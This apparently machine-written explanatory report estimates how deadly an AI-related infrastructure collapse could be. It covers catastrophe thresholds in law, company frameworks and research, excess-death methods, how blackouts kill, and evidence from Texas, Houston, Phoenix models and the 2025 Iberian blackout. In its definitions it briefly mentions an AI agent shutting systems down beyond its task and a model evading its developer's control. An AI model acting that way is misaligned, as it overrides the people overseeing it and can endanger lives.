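# How deadly could an AI-related infrastructure collapse be, compared with a major non-nuclear war?

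## What is a catastrophic infrastructure failure short of extinction, and how is its toll measured?

Infrastructure means the shared systems that supply a population with basic services: electricity, drinking water and sewerage, communications, fuel, transport, and the networks that move food, medicine and money. A kitchen tap, for example, depends on reservoirs, treatment works, pumps and pipes that few households could replace. Most people can put up with an outage of an hour or two, but one that lasts days or weeks over a large area kills some of them, mainly by cutting off medical care, clean water, food, heating or cooling. The failure is catastrophic when it kills large numbers of people, although lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree enormously about how many. It falls short of extinction as long as humanity survives and can rebuild.

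Artificial intelligence is relevant because companies use it to help run infrastructure and because attackers can use it against that infrastructure. A non-nuclear war is a natural comparison because it also kills many people by depriving them of services, in addition to those it kills through violence.

Large failures tend to spread in one of two ways. In a cascading failure, one system fails and causes the systems that depend on it to fail. In a tall block of flats, for example, a power cut stops the pump that lifts water to the roof tank, and some hours later the upper floors run out of water, although the water main still works. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or a weakness. One faulty software update can freeze a supermarket's tills, a station's ticket machines and a clinic's check-in screens on the same morning because they all run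 the same program. Restoring the power restarts the pump, but fixing the tills does not fix the clinic's screens, and a backup that runs the faulty program will fail too. Dependence on AI could make common-mode failures more frequent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions rely on shared models or decision systems, failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated may become correlated.

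An infrastructure failure is AI-related if AI causes, enlarges or prolongs it, through misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action by an AI system. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a water company is misusing it, and a tool that produces a badly wrong forecast of demand on a power grid has malfunctioned. An AI agent that goes beyond its assigned task and shuts something down has taken unauthorised action. The definition also covers failures that AI did not start. If a storm cuts the power and a faulty AI tool then prolongs the outage by two days by sending repair crews to the wrong places, only those two days are AI-related.

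### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by California State Assembly staff. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds as California's law. No federal statute overrides either law. Federal attempts to do so had by late November taken the form of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC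 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Both statutes are much narrower than the definition of an AI-related failure given above. They apply only to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang supervised a frontier model throughout an attack that blacked out a city and killed 200 people, the cyberattack clause, on a plain reading, would not cover those deaths. Neither statute would cover a malfunction in a grid operator's small forecasting program, however many people it killed, because the program is not a frontier model.

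The threshold is low because crossing it mostly triggers paperwork. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If such a risk materialises and does harm, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovery under AGORA's text, or within 72 hours under New York State Senate's text. Both texts shorten the limit to 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Fifty casualties is a reasonable threshold for requiring a report, but it gives little idea of how high the toll of an infrastructure collapse might be.

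OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a much higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even two thousand casualties would be forty times the figure in the statutes. OpenAI says the high bar helps give the worst risks the attention they deserve. The company also uses the lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. That document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, and acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the *Preparedness Framework* was being rewritten, so the higher threshold may change. OpenAI was still applying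 the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That rating describes what a model can do and includes no estimate of how many people would die if someone misused it.

Researchers who study risks to humanity as a whole set much higher thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, editors of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considered ten million deaths enough for a global catastrophe and ten thousand too few. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today.

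Grey and Segerie (2025) use a similar figure in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but with a different meaning. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of humanity, and a blackout can affect people without doing them lasting harm. They class AI failures that cause regional power outages as local, and list a cyberattack that cripples one nation's critical infrastructure among the catastrophic risks. Only India and China have enough inhabitants for such an attack to affect a tenth of humanity by itself, so the figure is best read as a rough guide.

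The table places these thresholds on a scale from 100 to 100 million deaths, with one entry below that range and one above it. It also marks the lower limit of a major war, defined here as a war with at least 100,000 direct and indirect deaths combined.

| Deaths | What lies at that level |
|---|---|
| 50 (below the scale) | "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York, serious injuries included |
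| 100 | The earlier Californian draft, serious injuries included |
| Thousands | "Severe harm" for OpenAI, grave injuries included |
| 100,000 | Lower limit of a major war |
| 10 million | A global catastrophe for Bostrom and Ćirković |
| 50 to 100 million | The influenza pandemic of 1918, in the range Grey and Segerie give |
| About 800 million (above the scale) | A tenth of humanity |

The highest threshold is sixteen million times the lowest. An event can therefore be a catastrophe to California lawmakers but far too small to interest a scholar of global risk, and an argument about whether AI could cause "catastrophic" infrastructure failure may be only about the word's definition. None of these thresholds falls between the thousands and ten million deaths, where most of the comparison with war has to take place, so a death toll is more useful in that range than a label.

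### Where recovery ends

Whether a disaster is existential depends on whether humanity can recover, not on the death toll alone. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, as catastrophic because the survivors' societies recovered. They reserve "existential" for threats from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a catastrophe non-existential if humans survive, enough of civilisation's capacity survives or can be restored, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over their future. In their view, recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. By this test, a process that left humanity permanently powerless would be existential even if it killed almost no one, while an infrastructure collapse that killed 100 million people might not be.

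The line is harder to draw when harm builds up gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, which most of the literature has in mind, one abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the "accumulative" route, a series of smaller AI-driven disruptions weakens the systems that society depends on, until a modest shock sets off cascading failures from which there is no recovery. For infrastructure, this might mean that a country suffers a serious AI-related outage every year. Each outage kills a few hundred people, ends within days and would pass the recovery test at the time. But each also uses up spare equipment, wears out repair crews and erodes public trust in the authorities, so the next one lasts longer. Eventually an ordinary storm sets off an irreversible collapse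 that none of the attacks or malfunctions could have caused alone.

Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual, describing a mechanism but not where the critical threshold lies. For a country's power and water, the mechanism works only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. That is far from certain, because a bad outage also persuades governments and utilities to buy spare parts and rehearse their emergency plans. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, consider an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable. Even so, Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason to treat the label "non-existential" as provisional, because it depends partly on how vulnerable a failure leaves people to the next one.

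### Counting the dead

Few death certificates mention a blackout. If a woman with heart disease dies in an overheated flat on the third day without power, the doctor will probably record heart disease as the cause. Epidemiologists therefore count excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in the same place and period without the event. They estimate the expected number from earlier years, adjusting for the season and for changes in the population.

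Excess deaths include both direct and indirect deaths. Direct deaths come from violence or physical impact, such as a bomb or an explosion at a power station. Indirect deaths come from the resulting loss of care, water, food, heat or cooling. In a blackout that begins with software, almost all the deaths are likely to be indirect. Published war tolls often count only people who died by violence, so comparing them with the excess deaths from a blackout would make war look less deadly by comparison than it is. A fair comparison counts direct and indirect deaths for both events.

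The method is less reliable for small tolls. A region of ten million people with a typical death rate of nine per thousand a year loses about 1,730 people in an ordinary week. Chance alone can move that number by about 80 in either direction, and influenza and the weather add further variation. Fifty extra deaths, the threshold for catastrophe in Californian law, would be impossible to distinguish from this variation, though five thousand would be unmistakable. The toll also depends on the period chosen, since some people who die in the first week would have died within the month anyway, while others die from the interruption long after service is restored.

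To estimate a toll in advance, or to compare failures of different sizes, analysts need a unit of exposure. A person-day without service is one person lacking a basic service for one day, so a million people without power for a week make seven million person-days. Dividing the excess deaths by the millions of person-days gives the death rate per million person-days. The basic formula then adds up the toll day by day:

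D = N₁r₁ + N₂r₂ + … + N_T r_T

Here D is the number of excess deaths from the loss of service, N is the number of people without service on a given day, in millions, r is the excess death rate that day, per million person-days, and T is the last day on which anyone is without service. Deaths caused directly by whatever started the failure are additional to D. Someone who lacks both power and water counts once in N, and the double loss raises r.

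The rate r rises in extreme heat or cold, and as the failure continues and batteries run flat and stocks of fuel, water and medicine run down. It also depends on vulnerability, which is how likely a given population is to die from a given loss of service. N depends on the restoration curve, which plots the share of affected people who have service back against time. Resilience is the ability of systems and communities to limit harm during a failure and to restore service. Quick repairs reduce N, while a neighbour's generator or a well-stocked clinic reduces r.

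The numbers in this example are invented, and real death rates have to be estimated from real blackouts. Suppose that two million people lack power on the first day, 1.5 million on the second, one million on the third, half a million on the fourth and none on the fifth. Suppose also that the blackout causes 1 extra death per million person-days without power on each of the first two days, 3 on the third and 5 on the fourth. The toll is then 2 + 1.5 + 3 + 2.5, or nine deaths over five million person-days. More people die on the fourth day than on the first, although only a quarter as many lack power.

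The same arithmetic can isolate AI's contribution. If a faulty AI tool stopped repair crews from reconnecting everyone by the end of the second day, the toll without the fault would have been 3.5 deaths. The fault accounts for the other 5.5, about 60 per cent of the total, though it added only 30 per cent of the person-days. The calculation can also represent Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, in which each failure in a series would begin with a higher r and a slower restoration curve than the one before.

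A death rate r taken from a blackout in one city would probably be too low for a blackout across a whole country. A city that loses power can get ambulances, generators and water tankers from neighbouring cities, and can send patients to hospitals that still have power. Much of that help would be unavailable if the whole country lost power. The simplest estimates for very large failures multiply the rate from a past blackout by many more person-days, which relies on the doubtful assumption that the rate stays the same however many people lose service.

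## How do people die when power and water stop, and who dies first?

People die in a blackout when something that keeps them alive runs out. The battery in a breathing machine lasts hours, a person with kidney failure can usually manage a few days without dialysis, and a bottle of tablets may last a month. The death rate therefore changes from day to day, and the people most at risk on the first night are often not those most at risk in the third week.

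### The first hours

Home medical equipment is among the first things to fail. Most devices have backup batteries that last only three to eight hours, according to *Power outages can threaten the lives of medical device users* (Dean and Asmussen, 2026). Longer outages are fairly common. Between 2018 and 2021, people in more than half of US counties had at least one that lasted over eight hours. The users in most danger depend on ventilators, which breathe for them, or on oxygen concentrators, which draw oxygen from room air.

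Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. More than 4.5 million of its members live at home and rely on powered equipment, certain health services such as oxygen deliveries, or both, according to Finne (2025), in *HHS emPOWER Program*. NOAA's *emPOWER Map* gives an older count of 2.4 million, which covers equipment alone. Neither number is a forecast of deaths, because the equipment listed in HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography* includes electric beds and wheelchairs as well as ventilators and implanted heart pumps. When the equipment stops, a wheelchair user is stranded, but a ventilator user can die within minutes unless someone takes over the breathing by hand. The counts also leave out everyone who is not on Medicare, including most children.

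Carbon monoxide, by contrast, often kills healthy people. Burning fuel gives off this colourless, odourless gas, which builds up when people run a generator in a garage or light a barbecue indoors. A 5.5-kilowatt generator produces as much of it as six cars, according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning and Flooding*. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health* cites a study of disasters that attributed 83 per cent of fatal carbon monoxide poisonings to generators. Toronto's emergency departments diagnosed 98 cases of poisoning during an ice storm in December 2013, compared with two to seven in the same period of earlier years, according to *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada*.

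Children are also at risk. In New York state, four hours without power was enough to raise their odds of carbon monoxide poisoning, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. Safety and Health Magazine reported from the same research that the risk for children aged five and under rose by more than 50 per cent when an outage hit at least 1 per cent of homes, and by more than 150 per cent when it hit at least 20 per cent.

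Meanwhile, help becomes harder to reach. Traffic lights and lifts stop at once, and so do mobile phone masts that have no backup power. *Insights and decision support for home health care services* (Rest and Hirsch, 2021) reports that emergency calls in New York rose by 103 per cent during the blackout of August 2003. According to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, researchers who studied the deaths in that blackout suspected that climbing stairs, slow ambulances and closed pharmacies had contributed. The effort of carrying water up many flights of stairs may kill someone with a weak heart.

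### Cold, heat and missed treatment

After the first day or so, temperature matters more than accidents. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the electricity grid in Texas, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to it. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* gives the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia and frostbite | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by lost dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
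| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fires | 10 |
| Falls, a drowning and related injuries | 9 |

Cold caused about two-thirds of the storm deaths in Texas's official count, and accidents, fires and fumes caused about a quarter. These proportions probably understate the share of deaths from illness. The state's health department, Texas DSHS (2021), counted a death only when a medical certifier confirmed that the storm had contributed, which is much easier to do for a poisoning than for a heart attack in a cold bedroom. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in Texas in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. Most of the deaths missing from the official count probably looked natural.

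Texan officials also used the word "direct" differently. Under this report's definition, someone who freezes at home because the heating has failed is an indirect death. The officials classed 148 of the 246 deaths as direct (Svitek, 2022), but only 85 of the 246 had a cause other than cold, so at least 63 of the direct deaths must have been from cold.

Heat usually kills more slowly than a failed ventilator. The body cools itself by sweating and pumping more blood to the skin, which strains the heart. Most people can keep this up through a hot day if they can recover in a cool room at night, but a blackout takes away the cool room. *The disaster no major U.S. city is prepared for*, a Washington Post investigation by Kommenda, Osaka and Ducroquet, covers the blackout that followed Hurricane Beryl in Houston in July 2024. In it, Eric Klinenberg, a sociologist who wrote a book about Chicago's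 1995 heat wave, puts the breaking point at about 36 to 48 hours.

French death records support the idea that hot days compound one another. Callahan, Trok and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of days in France before 2003 in *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality*. Compared with two days at 20°C, a day averaging 30°C raised deaths by 76 per cent if the day before had averaged 20°C, and by 136 per cent if the day before had also averaged 30°C. The effect was much weaker after 2003, so it is not biologically fixed. Still, it is a good reason to expect r, in the formula for a blackout's toll, to be higher on the third hot day than on the first.

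Missed medical treatment becomes dangerous over the same few days. Most dialysis patients are treated about three times a week because fluid and waste build up dangerously between sessions. Jaymar Wilson, a 40-year-old in Houston whom Kommenda and colleagues interviewed, had dialysis at home every night. After two days without it, his legs had swollen to twice their normal size, and he was nauseous and dizzy. He had also thrown out his insulin, which usually keeps for about four weeks at room temperature but spoils faster in a very hot house. To cool down, he sat in his air-conditioned car for a few minutes at a time. His power came back after seven days, but the surge broke his home air conditioner.

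Hospitals fill up quickly when the power fails. Most of Houston's local clinics had no generators, so their patients went to emergency rooms, and almost a week after the storm one emergency doctor described the region's hospitals as gridlocked. The internet also failed, which cut doctors off from records and scans even where there was power. Hospital generators typically run out of fuel within days unless tankers can get through, and they may break down sooner. Rest and Hirsch note that most of the problems hospitals reported in the 2003 blackout came from failing generators and from the citywide loss of tap water and sewage disposal.

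Patients at home depend on people as well as machines. Rest and Hirsch worked with the Austrian Red Cross to map how a blackout would affect home nursing. Nurses receive their schedules electronically and travel by public transport or by cars that need fuel, so they would make fewer visits. Patients who miss visits get sicker and need more care, which worsens the shortage. Relatives who might help would also have trouble travelling. The cause-and-effect diagram doesn't estimate deaths, but this feedback loop could raise r even if the number of people without power stayed the same.

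### When the outage lasts for weeks

Water usually fails later than power because reservoirs and tanks keep some taps running for hours or days. People survive only a few days without drinking, so once tap and bottled water run out, they drink whatever water they can find. Sewage pumps also need electricity, and when they stop, untreated sewage can reach rivers and cellars. Rest and Hirsch list sewage contamination and foodborne disease among the effects of the 2003 blackout, which lasted only days.

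Deaths from infection come later because germs have to spread and multiply before people fall ill. Infants and frail older people are the most likely to die of dehydration from diarrhoea. Rich countries are not necessarily safer in this respect, since *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health* suggests that people who seldom use refrigerators may cope better with losing them. Clean water, rehydration and antibiotics prevent most of these deaths, but all three depend on deliveries. Where sanitation has broken down completely, cholera becomes a danger, as it has in several wars.

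Medicines run out on a similar timescale. Many people keep a month's supply of tablets or less, and closed pharmacies become a serious threat when that supply ends. Some people who got through the first week without difficulty are then at risk, such as those who take medicine to control epilepsy or to prevent rejection of a transplant. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Immediate Public Health and Emergency Response Planning* links excess deaths after Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, to lost access to health care. If an outage lasts for months, food may become the main limit on survival.

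### The three-city study

The most detailed estimate of deaths from a blackout during a heat wave comes from Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*. They simulated a five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, once with the power on and once with it off. They used severe heat waves from the 1980 to 2009 records (August 1995 in Atlanta, June 1994 in Detroit and July 2006 in Phoenix), but none of the three cities has ever had such a heat wave and a blackout together.

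Stone and colleagues used a weather model to estimate the outdoor temperature for each square kilometre and a building model to estimate the temperature inside typical houses and flats. They then placed a synthetic population in those homes, with ages, incomes and occupations that matched census data, and used surveys of how people spend their time to determine where each resident was at each hour. From this they calculated the average temperature each person would experience, indoors and out.

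In the blackout version, every home loses power for 48 hours. Power then returns over the next 72 hours, starting with the homes closest to electrical substations. Nobody leaves home, and people open their windows whenever that would cool the rooms. The table shows the results. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures and assumes that power returns at a steady pace, so the average resident spends three and a half days without it.

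| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 420,000 | 713,770 | 1,445,630 |
| Outdoor temperature | 25–36°C | 22–35°C | 32–45°C |
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Heat deaths, power on | 2 | 107 | 19 |
| Heat deaths, power off | 6 | 221 | about 13,250 |
| Extra deaths per million person-days without power | about 3 | about 46 | about 2,600 |

The Phoenix toll is almost 1 per cent of the population. The paper gives it as approximately 13,250, but secondary accounts, including the one by the Federation of American Scientists, often give 12,800. The paper also describes the increase in Phoenix's death rate as about 700 per cent, but its rates, 1.3 and 917 deaths per 100,000 people, differ by a factor of about 700.

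Air conditioning explains much of the pattern. When the power is on, more people die of heat in Detroit than in Phoenix because nearly half of Detroit's homes have no central cooling. Fewer people there have cooling to lose, so a blackout raises the average temperature that people experience by 1.6°C, compared with more than 6°C in Phoenix. Cities where air conditioning prevents most heat deaths can therefore be extremely vulnerable to blackouts.

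Stone and colleagues also estimated that emergency department visits rise from 76 to about 12,540 in Atlanta, and from 260 to about 816,570 in Phoenix, which is more than half the population. Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds.

Changes to a city could lower the toll. In the simulated Phoenix blackout, the death rate would fall by 66 per cent if every roof reflected most of the sunlight that fell on it, and by 27 per cent if trees shaded half of each street. A warmer climate would raise the toll. With a comparable heat wave late this century, under a high-emissions scenario, the death rate would roughly double in Atlanta and Phoenix and nearly quadruple in Detroit.

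### Is the Phoenix figure believable?

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumption that everyone stays at home. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that many people would travel somewhere cooler if a blackout were local, as people in Houston did when they drove to nearby towns or checked into hotels with generators. The simulation also leaves out evacuations and emergency generators, so it probably overestimates deaths in a single-city blackout. Assuming that people stay at home is much more reasonable for a blackout across several states, where petrol pumps fail and nearby towns have also lost power. Public cooling centres would help few people, since those in each of the three cities could hold at most 1 or 2 per cent of residents.

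The way the study turns heat into deaths is a bigger problem. Epidemiologists have measured how deaths in a city rise with the outdoor temperature, but nobody has a similar curve for the temperature that people actually experience. Stone and colleagues therefore converted one into the other. With the power on, they fitted a relationship that in simplified form is

E = a + bT

where E is the temperature a person experiences, T is the temperature at the airport, b is the effect of one extra degree outdoors, and a depends on the person and the home. They then turned it round to find the outdoor temperature that would normally go with the heat experienced in a blackout:

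T′ = (E − a) / b

The paper applies the existing mortality curves to T′, the equivalent outdoor temperature. But air conditioning makes b small, because a thermostat keeps E almost constant whatever the weather. If ten extra degrees outdoors raised E by only one degree, b would be 0.1, and the formula would turn the blackout's 6.4°C rise in Phoenix's average E into a 64°C rise in T′. This value of b is invented, but a calculation from the paper's own results suggests that something similar happened.

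At the typical death rate used earlier, nine per thousand a year, about 180 people would die in Phoenix in an ordinary five days and about 13,000 in a year. In the simulation, heat kills as many people in five days as the city would normally lose in a year, so the average risk of death is about 75 times its usual level. According to the figures Stone and colleagues list for Phoenix, each extra degree raises the risk by about 5.5 per cent. If the curve continued at that slope, a 75-fold risk would require an equivalent outdoor temperature of more than 110°C for at least some residents, but the data behind the curve end at a daily average of 40.6°C.

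The same method may underestimate deaths in Atlanta. Deaths there rise by only 1.3 per cent per degree, because nearly everyone had air conditioning on the days that produced the data. Stone and colleagues then apply that rate to people whose air conditioning has stopped. They estimate four extra deaths in a city of 420,000 during a heat wave that reaches 36°C, which seems implausibly few.

Stone and colleagues support the Phoenix result by pointing out that heat killed 130 of the roughly 8,200 homeless people in the county that includes Phoenix in 2021, or about 1.6 per cent. But those deaths occurred over a whole warm season. If they were spread evenly over five months, the daily death rate would be less than a tenth of the rate in the simulation. Stone and colleagues also note that homeless people differ from other residents in their health and in how used they are to heat.

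A simpler method gives a much lower toll. Dessler (2024), in *How many people did the Beryl blackout kill?*, assumed that heat would kill people in a heavily air-conditioned city without power at the same rate as in Chicago or Seattle, where people are less used to it, and applied those cities' mortality curves to the hotter city's temperatures. For a blackout in Phoenix, the two curves gave 1,200 and 2,800 deaths, between a tenth and a fifth of the figure in the three-city study. Dessler calls his assumption "bold" and says the results are good only to an order of magnitude. Chicago and Seattle also never stay as hot as Phoenix for days on end, so his method requires extrapolation too, though less than the three-city study.

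Standard curves may predict too few deaths in extreme heat. Callahan and colleagues tested one on the French heat wave of August 2003, using only earlier data. It predicted 7,222 deaths, but there were about 15,900 excess deaths. When they allowed for the effect of consecutive hot days, the prediction rose to 14,957. The curves also come from times when hospitals had power and free beds, and in the simulation they would have neither. However, an error of a factor of two is much smaller than the gap between Dessler's estimates and 13,250.

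Evidence from a real outage in hot weather is partly reassuring. In September 2019 a typhoon cut power in 46 of 136 districts around Tokyo. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the districts that kept power. Ambulance journeys for heat illness doubled over the first three days, and deaths from all causes rose by 11 per cent. But the study found little sign that hot days became deadlier as more electricity was lost. For a 20 per cent loss of electricity, the estimated change in the risk of death from heat was a 5 per cent reduction, with a margin of error from a 25 per cent reduction to a 22 per cent increase. The weather was also much milder than in the Phoenix scenario, averaging about 28°C on the day of the typhoon.

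A death toll in the low thousands seems more credible for Phoenix, though nobody can rule out the upper scenario of 13,250. Even the lower toll, in one city, would exceed the 702 excess deaths that BuzzFeed News estimated for all of Texas in 2021.

### A second estimate, for Houston

Kommenda and colleagues built a simplified version of the three-city model for Houston. Their scenario combined a severe five-day heat wave with a 48-hour blackout across the metropolitan area, and the worst-affected homes went without power for up to five days. They estimated 600 to 1,500 deaths, compared with about 50 in the same heat wave with the grid working. Three independent researchers checked the model's main assumptions.

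The Houston area has roughly 7.5 million people. If power returned at the same steady pace as in the calculation for the three cities, the blackout would cause about 20 to 55 extra deaths per million person-days. That is close to the rate for Detroit and far below the 2,600 for Phoenix.

Dessler also estimated how many deaths a blackout would cause in Houston, using temperatures from a very hot spell in August 2011. He got 232 with one mortality curve and 863 with the other, so the upper part of his range overlaps with the lower part of the Post's. The overlap is encouraging but far from conclusive, because both methods depend on the same kind of mortality curve and the heat waves differ.

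Dessler estimated that the actual blackout after Beryl, which came in milder weather, caused between 63 and 361 heat deaths. Almost two weeks after the hurricane, Fortune (2024) reported at least 23 storm-related deaths in Texas from all causes. Recorded heat deaths after other storms are similarly low. PreventionWeb's *How heat combined with Hurricane Beryl to cause misery in Houston* mentions eight after Hurricane Laura in 2020 and ten after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Official counts miss many heat deaths, so they cannot show whether Dessler's range is right.

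All these models cover only heat. They leave out other deaths, such as those of ventilator users whose batteries run down and people who fall on dark stairs and cannot call for help. The full toll in Houston or Phoenix would therefore be higher than the heat deaths, though the difference is probably small compared with the uncertainty about Phoenix.

### Who is most at risk

Age is the clearest risk factor. In Texas, 125 of the people who died of hypothermia were 60 or older, according to Insurance Journal (2022). *Estimated mortality attributable to the urban heat island* reports that people aged 75 or over accounted for 286 of an estimated 370 heat deaths in London's record heat of July 2022, when the power stayed on. Older bodies regulate temperature less well, and older people are more likely to have a weak heart or rely on medical equipment. But in the New York blackout of 2003, the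 most vulnerable group was people aged 65 to 74. One possible reason is that more of them than older people lived independently and had to climb the stairs themselves.

After a storm, people with savings can hold out longer by paying for a hotel or a generator, which cost upwards of $1,000 in Houston. Dean and Asmussen examined more than 2,600 American households with medical devices and found that about 60 per cent were financially secure homeowners, the group most likely to own a backup generator. About 7 per cent belonged to the poorest group, mostly low-income renters in cities, who had almost no backup. Nearly 58 per cent of this group had received a disconnection notice within a year, and one in eight had needed medical attention because their home had become too hot or too cold. Some renters who can afford solar panels or permanent backup power still can't get them, because only a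 landlord can install them.

When the power fails in hot weather, people's homes can affect their risk of dying as much as their wealth does. On a 37°C day, a well-insulated, shaded house in Houston might stay at about 27°C without power, while a similar house with no insulation and full sun would become almost as hot as the air outside. Many of the people who died in France's 2003 heat wave lived in small flats directly under zinc roofs, which trapped the heat. Opening a window helps on a cool night, but some people in Houston kept theirs shut because they feared burglars.

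These risks combine, and neighbours can offset only some of them. Rosie McCutcheon, 66, of Houston, had undergone five back operations and moved around her house on rolling office chairs because she could not afford a wheelchair. She was looking after an 11-month-old grandchild when the power failed. Neighbours ran an extension cord from their generator to power a large fan for the family, but the generator could not carry the load. The family ran out of food two days before the power came back. Neighbours can help most when they have something to spare, which becomes less likely as a blackout spreads and lasts longer.

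Isolated people may not get even that much, because nobody knows they need it. Official lists are meant to record who needs help, but few of these people are on them. In a 2013 trial in New Orleans, insurance claims identified 611 Medicare members with oxygen concentrators or ventilators. Only 15 of them were on the city's register of people with special needs, and eight were on the electricity company's, according to Finne.

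After the deaths of 2003, France began sending people to visit those who live alone during hot spells and expanded air conditioning in places such as nursing homes. Callahan and colleagues estimate that these and other changes would cut the deaths from a similar heat wave by 77 per cent. A blackout would stop the air conditioning, though the visits could continue.

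## How many people have real blackouts and infrastructure failures killed?

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The outage lasted about ten hours, in mild spring weather, and affected more than 50 million people. According to *Blackout in Spain*, Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and a government report in June blamed a technical failure. Officials reported eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four were from fumes or fires, which are common hazards when people improvise light, heat or power at home.

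The blackout's count of eight deaths among 50 million people is probably far too low, because few death certificates mention a blackout. Most of the deaths a blackout causes are likely to show up only as a rise in total deaths.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated how many people would have died that week if the power had stayed on. They used daily deaths since 2010 in 22 regions with a combined population of about 55 million, split by sex and into three age groups. To these they fitted a model that in simplified form is

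log(expected death rate) = constant + holiday + temperature + region + weekday + week of the year + long-term trend

The left-hand side is a logarithm, so each term raises or lowers the death rate by a percentage. The temperature term includes temperatures from the previous 21 days because cold weather keeps causing deaths for weeks. Konstantinoudis and Riou excluded weeks when either country had more than 100 confirmed COVID-19 deaths, but kept the rest of the pandemic years so that the model would reflect recent trends.

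They then tested the model on weeks when nothing unusual had happened. They trained it on data up to the end of 2024, predicted deaths in the first week of 2025 and compared the prediction with the actual number. Then they added that week to the training data and predicted the next one, and so on up to 27 April. They did this with three versions of the long-term trend and kept the one that predicted best. They used that version to predict deaths from 28 April to 4 May and subtracted the prediction from the actual number.

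| Excess deaths | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| That day and the next two | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
| Whole week | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent chance of including the true figure if the model is right. Only the three-day total for Spain, 167 deaths, is clearly above zero. It is 24 times the number of deaths that officials had confirmed, and even the bottom of the interval is four times that number. The paper describes the 167 deaths as a 2.4 per cent increase, but about 3,480 people would normally die in Spain in three days at that time of year, so the increase was closer to 5 per cent.

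Women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of the 167 deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou consider this consistent with disruption to home nursing, outpatient clinics and care homes. This is plausible, but results for small groups need caution because testing enough groups will produce a striking result by chance. For example, deaths among people of the same age in Portugal were 28 below expectation on the day of the blackout (interval 4 to 54 below), a drop that the power cut is unlikely to have caused.

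The regional pattern is also hard to interpret. If the blackout caused the deaths, regions that waited longer for power should generally have had more excess deaths, but nobody has published restoration times in enough detail to check. Andalusia was one of only two Spanish regions with signs of excess deaths on the day of the blackout, although parts of it had power again by about 5 p.m.

### Deaths brought forward

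The Spanish excess shrank from 167 over three days to 72 over the week, with an interval that easily includes zero. One possible reason is mortality displacement, also called harvesting. Some people who die in a disaster are so ill that they would have died within days or weeks anyway, so a spike in deaths is followed by a dip. If a blackout brought 100 deaths forward by four days, a three-day count might show 100 excess deaths, while a two-week count would show none.

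In Spain, the estimates imply about 95 fewer deaths than expected over the last four days of the week. This looks like displacement, but it could also be chance. A ten-hour blackout probably does most of its harm early, while random variation in the number of deaths keeps building up, so the effect is harder to detect over a longer period. An excess of 167 is well inside the interval for the whole week, so the weekly figures don't show whether the victims lost a few days of life or several years.

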